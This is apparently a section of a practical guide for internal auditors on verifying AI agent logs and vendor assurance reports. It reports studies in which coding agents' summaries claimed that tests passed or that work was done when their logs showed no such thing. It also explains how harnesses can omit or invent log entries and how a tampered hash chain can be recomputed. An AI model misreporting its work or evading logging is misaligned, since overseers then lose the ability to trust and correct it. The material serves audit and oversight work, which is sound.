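Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but neither had been published by July 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is its European counterpart, written for the AI Act by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European text had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. ISO's list of new standards for that month (ISO, 2026) does not include ISO/IEC 24970.

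Either standard could be published at short notice, so an auditor should check its status before citing it. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI Act standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, and comments are held over to the next version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a published standard is presumed to meet the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

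Auditors can still draw questions from the drafts. According to VDE's summary of the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a system should write log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring checks it, and when a person intervenes. Entries on errors should cover the failed operation, any retries or fallbacks, whom the system notified and how it recovered. The draft does not prescribe a format, but an annex offers a sample data structure.

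The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ties a provider's choice of which events to log to hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications and the monitoring duties in the Act. It also calls for continual reassessment of the list. At a company that builds high-risk systems, an auditor could ask for that list, the risk behind each event and the date of the last reassessment, then trigger several of the events in a test system and check whether they appear in the log.

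### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the system wrote them. Ordinary logs provide no evidence of this. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven widely used tools for tracing AI agents and found that none provides cryptographic evidence of tampering. An administrator of the underlying database can edit or delete an entry without leaving evidence of the change. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is building a product to fill this gap, and so has an interest in reporting one.

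The usual remedy uses hashes, the kind of fingerprint that tied each attachment to its grant in Zhao's example. In a hash chain, each entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint covers both that stored value and its text. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

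The example below uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. Each entry has a numeric code that stands for its text. The function computes an entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the entry's code and keeping the last three digits. The fingerprint of entry 2 is 302, because 31 × 412 + 530 = 13,302.

| Entry | Event | Code | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
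|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent drafts a reply | 412 | 000 | 412 |
| 2 | Reviewer releases the reply | 530 | 412 | 302 |
| 3 | Supervisor turns on automatic sending | 777 | 302 | 139 |
| 4 | Agent sends an unreviewed email | 641 | 139 | 950 |
| 5 | Agent sends another | 208 | 950 | 658 |

On Monday, someone deletes entry 3 to keep the board from learning what happened over the weekend. Entry 4 still lists 139 as the previous fingerprint, but the entry before it is now entry 2, whose fingerprint is 302. The two numbers don't match, so any program that checks the chain will report a break.

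The same person then repairs the chain. Entry 4 gets 302 as its previous fingerprint, and its own fingerprint becomes 003, because 31 × 302 + 641 = 10,003. Entry 5's fingerprint becomes 301. After renumbering, the log has four entries with the fingerprints 412, 302, 003 and 301, and it passes every check. SHA-256 would not have prevented this, because the function is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can recompute the fingerprints.

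A checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint held by someone who doesn't run the system, exposes the change. If the logging software had emailed internal audit "five entries, 658" on Saturday night, the auditor would now find only four entries, with 301 as the latest fingerprint. The mismatch would prove that the log had changed, but the auditor would need a backup copy or the access records to identify the missing entry or who removed it.

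A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it. If the last one had been sent after entry 2, it would have recorded 302, which matches the rewritten log, so the auditor would not have detected the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate how long entries stay unprotected in a system that logs one event per second. A checkpoint every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds, and one every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes. With a nightly checkpoint at midnight, the supervisor could change that day's entries undetected until then.

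### Who should hold the checkpoints

Operators often sign their logs digitally, which stops outsiders from forging entries. But anyone who holds the signing key, including the operator, can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check in NovaFabric would detect it. Zhang also acknowledges that an administrator with full control of the machine could rebuild the entire log, and that detecting this would require a reference stored elsewhere.

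Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs requests to a customer's cloud account, can help by producing signed digests of its log files. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that these digests cover the delivery of the request records but not the text of an agent's prompts and answers. If a vendor says its logs are "integrity validated", the auditor should ask which logs it means.

Bindschaedler and colleagues post their checkpoints on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. This lets two companies in a dispute check a log without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They concede that internal audit doesn't need a blockchain and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. That is true as long as the people who run the agent don't also administer the storage. Emailing the checkpoints to the audit department on a schedule achieves much the same thing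 at almost no cost.

### Merkle trees and trusted timestamps

To check one entry against a checkpoint in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the hash of every entry between them, which could be a million entries. The auditor may also have to see those entries, most of them about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

The logging software pairs the entries' fingerprints and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. With eight entries, there are four pairs, then two groups of four, then the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprints of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor combines these with entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root in the checkpoint.

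Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Zhang measured 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes. A million entries need 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An auditor who kept the 32-byte root from last quarter's visit can use a related proof to check that today's log begins with the same entries the root covered, unaltered.

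A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. The operator sends a fingerprint of the record to a timestamping authority, an outside service that returns it with the current time and its own signature. The content of the log never leaves the firm. If the compliance department wrote its consent to automatic sending on Monday but dated it the previous Friday, the earliest timestamp covering the document would be Monday's. The timestamp can't prove that an event happened at the time the entry gives, and it is reliable only if the authority is honest and keeps its key safe.

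### Testing the log

These mechanisms suggest a test that an internal auditor can run in a few days, with some help from a programmer.

1. Export the log and recompute the chain with a program that the system's operators did not write. Using the vendor's verification tool alone amounts to asking the vendor.
2. Compare the result with checkpoints obtained directly from whoever holds them, and note the longest gap between two checkpoints.
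3. List every account that can write to the log, delete from it, change its retention period, switch it off or use its signing key. Include service accounts and the vendor's support staff. Anyone on the list who also runs the agent is a finding, as is any period when logging was off.
4. In a test copy, tamper with the log and see whether the checks notice, and whether the alert reaches a person.
5. Compare the clocks of the systems whose records the auditor plans to match.
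6. Read the retention settings, then retrieve an old record and reconstruct the decision from it.

For the tampering test, the auditor should know beforehand what each safeguard can detect.

| Change made in the test copy | Hash chain alone | Chain and outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Swap two entries | Detected | Detected |
| Delete the last entry | Missed | Detected |
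| Delete an entry and recompute the chain | Missed | Detected |
| Delete an entry newer than the last checkpoint and recompute | Missed | Missed |

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a similar test on a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, but missed them at the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. When they recorded a rival, internally consistent version of the log, the chain alone never detected it, but the outside checkpoints did at all ten positions. Their log was synthetic, but the result follows from how the chain works. The auditor's own test is worth running because a firm's software may not work as documented.

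Clock errors can produce false findings and hide real violations. Suppose a reviewer released an email 30 seconds before it was sent. If the drafting software's clock runs 40 seconds ahead of the email system's, the records show the release 10 seconds after the email was sent, and the auditor reports a violation that never happened. If the drafting software's clock runs 40 seconds behind, a release given 30 seconds too late appears to come 10 seconds early. The auditor should measure the difference between the clocks by sending a few test emails through both systems, and treat the order of any two events recorded closer together than that difference as unresolved. Clocks drift, so a difference measured in December is weak evidence of the difference in October.

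Retention settings show only what the firm intended to keep, so the auditor picks ten emails from the oldest month that should still be available and asks for everything in the first table of this section. The result might be ten audit records but only six transcripts, because a separate policy deletes chat text sooner. Or the log might list the agent's instructions as "version 14" when nobody kept that version's text. Encrypted records can be read only with a working key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if the stored content is lost, the fingerprint proves only that a record once existed. The auditor should also time the retrieval, since a record that takes five weeks to find won't help in an urgent investigation.

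### Full recording against privacy

A log that records everything would help an auditor, but it can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The firm's agent reads customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps medical reasons for returning a product. A complete log copies all of this into one more place, where more people might read or steal it.

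Storing the evidence of integrity separately from the content removes part of the conflict. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the chain contains fingerprints and basic details such as the time and the tool used, while the text is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a different key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The firm can later destroy the text and still verify the chain. But the event keys derive from a master key for each batch, so anyone who obtains that key, by court order for example, can read the entire batch. For the same reason, erasing a customer's record means destroying or replacing the batch key as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether that satisfies the GDPR.

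A fingerprint can also reveal the text it was computed from. If an entry contains only a phone number, anyone with the fingerprint can try every possible number until one matches. Adding a random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint prevents this, provided the firm stores the value with the text and deletes them together.

Another option is to remove sensitive details before storing the log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software does this and adds a signed statement that it removed something. After repairs to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted passwords and access keys and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Passwords and keys tend to follow recognisable patterns, but names and complaints don't, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the software would work on customer correspondence.

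For the firm's agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of prompts, drafts and reviewers' changes for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and to keep fingerprints and approvals for longer. The log can store a reference to the customer's file and a fingerprint of the version the agent read, instead of a copy of the whole file, but only if the order system keeps old versions. Otherwise, the fingerprint will show in December that the file has changed since October, and nobody will be able to tell what the agent read. Even an unaltered log may leave out events or contain false ones, since none of these techniques checks an entry against what happened.

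## How can an auditor tell whether a log is complete and true?

Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a document for a user without any reference to the document appearing in the audit log. Nobody had altered the log, so a hash chain over its entries would have passed verification.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the software company Pistachio, found the gap by chance on 4 July 2025, when he was trying to make Copilot write log entries to test a feature and noticed that they were unreliable. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he says he reported the problem immediately. Microsoft told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had pointed out the same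 gap at the Black Hat security conference a year earlier.

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that the fix would install automatically, so customers had nothing to do. But if a firm had cleared an employee in June because the log showed no access to a confidential file, it now had a reason to reopen the investigation, and Microsoft was not going to tell it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* relies on Korman's account alone, so it doesn't show how many firms' logs have gaps.

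Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, and heise online describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If the event was there without the name, an auditor who only counted entries would have found nothing wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates the two faults, calling an action "covered" if the log has an entry for it and "recoverable" if the entry holds enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Office 365 for IT Pros tried one request after the fix and found the file details in the log, which is good evidence only for that kind of request on that day.

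### What a seal leaves out

Zhao's argument about an email missing from the agent's log also applies to a sealed log. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints will pass verification even if the agent sent an email that the log omits, so they cannot show that the log is complete.

Financial auditors have long tested completeness separately. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books record every event). Auditors test occurrence by starting from an entry in the books and looking for outside evidence of it, and they test completeness by starting from the outside evidence and looking for the entry.

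An auditor who draws 60 entries from an AI agent's log and finds a delivered email for each has tested occurrence but not completeness. A missing entry can't be in the sample, however many entries the auditor draws.

### When the software writes a false log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful a seal is when the software that writes the log falsifies it. The study examined harnesses, the software that runs agents. A harness passes messages to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and usually writes the log.

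Researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding assistant, and modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers detected all 28 falsifications using a ledger they kept outside the harness.

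Those falsehoods were deliberate, but Dai and colleagues also found a harness that loses content without tampering. They ran SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding, as released. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, some tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing overall. SWE-agent accepts one call per turn. When the model requested several at once, or included an argument that the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and asked for another, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. These two causes account for 35 of the 37 missing calls.

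The log left out the refused calls. Those calls never ran, so no file changes went unrecorded as a result, but an investigator would want to know if the model had tried to delete customer records.

The number of gaps depended on the model. Dai and colleagues applied the same count to all their runs and found that SWE-agent's logs would have misled a reader in 4 of 28 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The harness was the same each time. An auditor should therefore test a log again whenever the vendor changes the model, even if the logging software is unchanged.

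Most of the harnesses did better than SWE-agent. Of the 365 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with their ledger, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A log with gaps looks as orderly as a complete one.

Ready-made tools offer little help with this. Dai and colleagues surveyed the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Only three kept an append-only log, and the framework itself wrote it. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found none. Human annotators checked other parts of the survey but not this one, and the survey left out closed-source products such as Claude Code. A firm can still add its own outside record to any of these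 frameworks.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and 20 human volunteers could detect a doctored log by reading it. They copied 115 genuine logs and made one change to each copy, either removing a message, altering one (for instance, by turning a failed test into a pass) or adding one that never existed. Each reader judged one log at a time, without seeing the other version.

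| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered logs, but it also flagged two in five genuine ones. Claude was best at telling altered logs from genuine ones, but it missed half of the alterations. It detected large alterations no more often than small ones.

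These figures describe careful forgeries, and cruder ones would be easier to detect. The researchers kept reworking their alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the false one. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, not trained investigators. Newer models may be better at noticing contradictions, but an omission may leave none. When the researchers asked Claude whether a log was faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

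The same three models correctly named the software fault in the agent's task in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, but in 17% or less when they had only the final code. An investigator who correctly diagnoses a fault from a log can therefore overestimate how trustworthy the log is.

The models also overrated their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked each model to quote the passages behind its answers and to label those that rested on something beyond the agent's own words. The share of such passages was 18, 46 and 55 percentage points lower in a mechanical check of who wrote each passage than in the models' labels. An audit department that uses an AI model to read logs should have a program label the author of every passage the model cites.

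### Comparing two accounts in both directions

A harness has to call the model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues placed a ledger at these two points that the harness could not write to. One part recorded every request to the model and every reply, and the other recorded every process that started and every file that changed.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log in two passes. The first looked for each ledger item in the log, and any it didn't find were omissions. The second looked for each log item in the ledger, and any it didn't find had been invented or changed.

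| | Logs the rules had not seen | Rules and exceptions all fixed before the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed messages found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Changed messages found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Invented messages found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Genuine logs wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The second column is stronger evidence because the researchers settled the program's whole list of exceptions before the first run of that test. The program needs this list because a harness writes some harmless text that never passes through the model. In the first test, the program flagged 37 of the 115 genuine logs when it used only the exceptions named beforehand, and one after the researchers extended the list. In the second test, it raised no false alarms. It did report missing items in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but those were tool calls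 that SWE-agent had really dropped.

The researchers checked whether the program had zero false alarms only because it never raised an alarm. They compared 199 genuine logs with the ledger from a different task, and the program flagged every one.

An auditor should expect the same trouble with exceptions. The first comparison of two business records will produce many innocent mismatches, and each exception written to clear them can also hide a real fault. It is safer to write the exceptions using one month's data and test them on the next month's.

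The ledger helped the program much more than it helped readers. When Dai and colleagues gave the AI models the ledger along with the log, the models named the software fault about as often as with the log alone. The researchers didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a person or model with both records might do better at that, but nobody has shown it. A program can do the matching with little code. The ledger and the comparison took about 230 lines, plus 15 to 26 for each log format.

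Another test shows why the ledger needs records of both model traffic and processes. The harness wrote a false test result in the log and gave the model the same result, so the record of model traffic contained it too. In all 11 runs where this happened, the record of processes still showed that the test had failed. For an auditor, the traffic record is good evidence of what the model was told, but not of what happened to the customer's order.

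The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks, none longer than seven minutes. A customer-service agent that runs for months across several systems would produce many more innocent mismatches, so the detection rates may not apply to it.

Dai and colleagues also assumed that the operator, who runs the system and keeps the ledger, is honest. This is a problem in an audit, because the operator is often the team being audited. To partly address this, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the second test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For two more harnesses tested later, they retrieved copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. An auditor who plans to rely on a provider's copies should find out early whether they exist and how long the provider keeps them.

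### What an agent reports about its own work

Managers rarely read logs. They read the summary that the agent writes when it finishes, which is an even weaker record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing summaries with the logs of 5,115 sessions by real developers. On average, the summaries mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

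Summaries should leave things out, and the typical one made four claims about a session of 59 actions, so the low share of actions they mention doesn't by itself show that agents mislead anyone. But a reader can't rely on a summary to learn what kinds of action the log contains. A language model that tried to list them from the summary alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries were almost as full for sessions in which the developer later changed the agent's code as for other sessions, so a thin summary wasn't much of a warning sign.

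Claims that the log does not support at all are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed no test run. Another reported creating a request to merge code, but its log showed only that it had looked at existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found such cases by hand among 99 claims and decline to estimate how common they are. The language model they used to judge claims at scale agreed poorly with the human coder and usually erred in the agent's favour. When an agent departed from its stated plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the work it did.

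All the sessions involved coding, and 83% came from one product, Claude Code. The study also treats the logs as complete and accurate, although the software that runs the agent wrote them. If the logs omitted calls, as SWE-agent's did, the summaries mentioned less than 9.4% of what the agents attempted.

If the firm's email agent reports at the end of the day that it "replied to 44 customers, all approved", the auditor should test that claim.

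### Finding a second record

Few firms have a purpose-built ledger, and an auditor can't create one for a past period. But most business actions leave a trace somewhere else.

| What the agent does | Where to look for an independent record | What that record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email | Mail server's delivery log | Whether a person read it first |
| Issues a refund | Bank or payment company's statement | Why the agent issued it |
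| Changes an order | The order database's own history of changes | What the agent had read beforehand |
| Calls the model | Provider's usage figures or bill | The text of the call |
| Receives an answer | Provider's stored copy, if one exists | What the agent did next |

The bill for model calls is the least obvious of these. OpenAI's usage data, for example, shows the number of requests to a model in each period and can break it down by API key, the credential a program uses to call the model. If the agent has its own key, the auditor can compare the provider's count with the number of model calls in the log. If several programs share a key, the count is nearly useless because it combines their calls.

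The auditor then works through the following steps.

1. List the actions that matter and the second record for each. An action without one goes on a separate list for test transactions.
2. Find out who can edit the second record, and get it directly from whoever keeps it. A mail server's log isn't independent if the administrators who run the agent can also change the log.
3. Export both records in full, and check that the exports are whole.
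4. Choose an identifier that appears in both records, such as the message ID of an email. Without one, the auditor has to match on recipient, time and content, and should recommend adding an identifier.
5. Match in both directions with a program, then compare the details of each matched pair.
6. Trace every mismatch to a cause before reporting it.

The third step matters because a search can leave out records that are in the log. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* describes how Microsoft changed a command that administrators use to search the audit log. Unless they added a particular setting, the command returned at most 120 records and gave no warning. An auditor who ran such a search could have wrongly concluded that a complete log was incomplete. Searching one day at a time and comparing the daily totals with the full export usually exposes a cap like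 this.

### A worked reconciliation

The firm's mail server shows 4,000 emails from the agent's address during the quarter, but the agent's log lists 3,987. A manager who compares the totals would say that the log is missing 13 emails, about 0.3%, and might not investigate.

Matching the message IDs shows that 3,968 emails appear in both records, 32 appear only on the mail server, and 19 appear only in the log. Most of these 51 mismatches cancelled out in the totals.

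| Where the email appears | Cause | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server only | Log lost its entries while the software restarted | 21 |
| Mail server only | An employee sent it by hand from the agent's address | 7 |
| Mail server only | No explanation found | 4 |
| Log only | Mail server refused a wrong address, but the log recorded "sent" | 12 |
| Log only | Sent just before midnight on the last day, delivered after it | 5 |
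| Log only | No trace on the mail server | 2 |

The five midnight emails are unmatched only because of the cut-off date, and the auditor can drop them after finding them in the next quarter's delivery log. The seven emails that the employee sent are a finding, even though they are not gaps in the agent's log. They show that a person is using the agent's account, so the agent's address no longer proves who wrote an email.

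The 21 lost entries matter most because their cause will recur. The auditor asks for the dates of every restart. If there were three in the quarter, and two happened at night when the agent was idle, the log may lose entries at every restart, and only the timing may have kept the loss this small. The restart may also have destroyed the approval records for those emails, in which case the auditor could not tell whether a person approved them.

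The 12 refused emails are a small example of a false log. The software recorded each email as "sent" when it handed it over, without checking whether it was delivered. Twelve customers got no reply, but the firm's reports counted them as answered.

That leaves six unexplained emails. To explain the four on the mail server, the auditor would need a record of which program or person logged in to send them. If the mail server doesn't keep that record, the auditor should recommend that it start. The two that appear only in the log may never have existed, and the auditor should read both entries in full.

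If the agent sent the four unexplained emails, it sent 3,993 in total, and its log has entries for 99.4% of them. The auditor can fairly give the board that figure, provided they also report that 21 of the 25 missing entries come from one restart.

Matching entries can still be wrong, so the program also compares the contents of the 3,968 pairs with the firm's email archive. The recipients match in every pair, but the text differs in 11 because reviewers had corrected the drafts and the log kept only the agent's version. An investigator who relied on the log would misquote the emails those 11 customers received.

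The mail server has no record of model calls that produced no email, so the auditor compares the log with the provider's count of requests from the agent's key. The provider counted 12,460 requests, and the log contains 12,412. The daily counts match on 88 of 90 days. Of the 48 extra requests, 31 fall on the day of the restart and 17 on a day when a developer borrowed the key for testing. Matching daily counts is weaker evidence than matching each call, because errors within a day can cancel out, as they did in the quarterly totals.

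### Sending test transactions

Some actions, such as Copilot's access to files, are recorded only once. By design, Microsoft's audit log records this access as a Copilot interaction, without adding the usual entry for a user opening a file. When the Copilot entry lacked the file's name, there was no file-access entry to compare it with. A customer could have found the gap by asking Copilot about files chosen beforehand and then looking for their names in the log; Korman did much the same by accident.

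Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of whether a log was complete. In August 2025, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent in Copilot Studio, made changes that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, and searched the log 24 hours later. The log had no entries for changes to how users sign in, to the settings that record conversations, or to who may use the agent, or for the publication of a new version.

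Microsoft rated the problem important and fixed it, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the log. A retest in November found that changes to sign-in and to conversation recording, the two kinds an investigator would need most, were missing again. Datadog still saw inconsistent logging when it published its article in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers replied that they could not reproduce it. An auditor can run the same test on the firm's own system in about a day, without having to decide who is right.

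An auditor testing whether a Microsoft log is complete needs to allow time for records to appear. Microsoft doesn't guarantee how long this takes, but it says 60 to 90 minutes is typical for core services such as email and file storage, and other services may take longer. An auditor who searches after ten minutes may mistake delayed records for missing ones.

Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends sending one harmless, made-up prompt and following it through the settings that could have stopped its text from appearing. This is a good way to diagnose a known problem, but one prompt is too few to show that a log is reliable. If the log drops half of the entries of some kind, one test has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five tests have a 3% chance. If the log drops one entry in five, the auditor needs 14 tests to have a 95% chance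 of seeing at least one gap.

Testing different kinds of event matters as much as repeating each test. SWE-agent's log, for example, was in order until the model made two requests at once. For the firm's agent, the auditor might choose 12 kinds of event and run each five times. The events should include awkward cases, such as a draft that the reviewer rejects, an order lookup that fails, an email with two attachments, a request that times out and a change to the approval setting. The auditor writes down the time, the account and the expected details of each test beforehand. The emails go to addresses that the audit department controls, and the team that runs the agent doesn't know which requests are tests.

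Suppose 56 of the 60 tests have an entry after 24 hours. The four missing entries all come from the five tests of failed order lookups. Five of the 56 entries, all for emails with attachments, lack the name of the file that the agent read. *Auditable Agents* would score this log at 93% for coverage (56 of 60) and 91% for fidelity (51 of 56).

The auditor shouldn't report those percentages to the board as a measure of how complete the log was over the quarter, because the auditor chose the mix of tests. Failed lookups may make up 8% of the tests but 1% or 30% of real traffic. The useful findings are that the log usually omits failed lookups and never names the attached files. Management can fix both problems, and the auditor can rerun those ten tests to see whether the fixes worked. As the Copilot Studio case shows, a fix can later stop working, so the firm should repeat the whole set of tests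 on a schedule and after every change of model or software.

Test transactions show how the log currently handles the kinds of event the auditor thought to test. Reconciliation covers past events and can uncover causes of error that nobody thought of, but only where a second record exists. Both methods would miss a file that an agent sent through a personal webmail page.

The practical way to keep a log complete is to close the routes that bypass it. In their second test, Dai and colleagues ran the agents on a network whose only exit was the program that wrote the ledger, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A firm can set up its mail gateway and firewall in the same way. The auditor can then ask the IT department to try connecting directly from the agent's server to an outside address, and check that the firewall blocks the attempt.

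## What do a vendor's certificates, audit reports and contracts prove?

Firewall records show which outside companies the firm's data reaches, as well as whether an agent can bypass its log. They are a good place to start an audit of vendors, because a firm can vet only the vendors it knows about. Management told the board that it vetted the email agent's vendor, but it may not know about the transcription service that two salespeople pay for on a company card.

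### Finding the vendors missing from the list

The IIA's third-party requirement makes auditors assess whether the organisation keeps an accurate, complete and current list of its third parties. A third-party relationship can rest on a contract, an agreement or "other means", so the list should include even a free AI tool that an employee signed up for with one click. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to check for a process that detects unapproved AI tools. A firm can have such a process and still miss most of the tools, so auditors should also test the list as they would a log, by comparing it with records that the list's owner doesn't write.

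| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, card statements and expense claims | Subscriptions that a team bought for itself | Free tools, and AI included in an existing fee |
| Sign-on records | Tools that staff opened with a work account, and permission they gave those tools to read mail or files | Tools that staff opened with a personal account |
| Network traffic | Connections from the firm's devices to the addresses of AI services | AI that runs behind another vendor's address, and use on private phones |
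| Administrator settings of software already bought | AI features that are switched on | Features that the vendor adds after the auditor looks |

Suppose the firm's list names nine AI products. The auditor finds three more in expense claims. Sign-on records show five unlisted tools, three of them new to the auditor, and network traffic shows four, one of them new. The settings of the firm's ordinary software reveal four more AI features that nobody asked for, including a meeting summariser in the video-call service. The list is therefore missing 11 of the 20 products found.

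The auditor also checks the list against the records. One of the nine listed products has had no payments or sign-ons since its contract ended in April, but its key for reading the order database still works. This is more urgent than most of the missing names.

AI features inside existing software are the hardest to find, because the fee, login and network address all stay the same. One clue is the vendor's list of subprocessors, the companies that handle customers' personal data on its behalf. Under the GDPR, a vendor with general permission to use subprocessors must tell customers before it adds or replaces one. The auditor compares today's list with last year's and looks for AI companies. Another clue is the documents a vendor offers. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page gives customers access to OpenAI's audit report, which suggests that OpenAI supplies some of Salesforce's features. The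 page's confidentiality terms bind both the reader and their employer, so an auditor should read them before clicking "accept" or quoting the report to the board.

### What the two types of SOC 2 report cover

Once the vendor list is reliable, the auditor can ask what evidence the firm holds on each vendor. The most common document is a SOC 2 report, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor chooses which of five categories the report covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

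A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of controls on a single date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) shows how limited that opinion is. It covers the evaluation platform of METR, a model-testing organisation, as of 1 August 2025. The accountant concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, and if Amazon, which hosts the platform, applied its own controls. The report lists METR's controls but no tests of whether anyone carried them out, so a company sending METR an unreleased model can't tell from it whether they were followed. The report also excludes the sandboxes where developers try things out.

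A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, which can vary a great deal. A report published by the compliance-software company OneTrust (2026) covers three categories over the twelve months to 30 April 2026, while the translation company in the worked reading below chose one category and three months.

Both types usually leave out the vendor's own suppliers. The accountant names the hosting company and lists the controls it should have, but gives no opinion on whether it has them. The customer has to get the hosting company's report separately.

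Many reports also rely on the customer to run certain controls, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. If the firm doesn't close them, the vendor's clean opinion doesn't cover the consequences. The auditor should add each of these controls to the audit plan and test it at the firm, which doesn't require the vendor's cooperation.

### Reading one report

Suppose the firm wants to translate customers' phone calls and is considering Verbum, a set of AI translation products. The seller offers OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025). The accountant gives a clean opinion, concluding that the controls were well designed and operated effectively in all material respects. Most of what matters to a buyer is outside that opinion.

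The report covers 1 August to 31 October 2024, but the accountant signed it on 8 May 2025, when its newest evidence was already six months old.

The only category is security. Nothing in the report tests whether Verbum translates correctly, which is what the firm's customers would care about most.

The accountant didn't examine Microsoft's Azure, which hosts the service. The description of the system also lists Google Cloud AI and IBM Watson among the company's "cognitive services", but the report classes only Azure as a subservice organisation, meaning an outside company whose controls the vendor depends on. The firm should ask whether customers' speech goes to Google or IBM and, if so, under what terms.

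Three controls failed their tests:

- None of the employees and contractors finished their yearly security training within the period.
- The company didn't complete its yearly security review of high-risk and critical vendors.
- Both of the departed users' accounts that the accountant sampled stayed open longer than the company's limit of seven business days.

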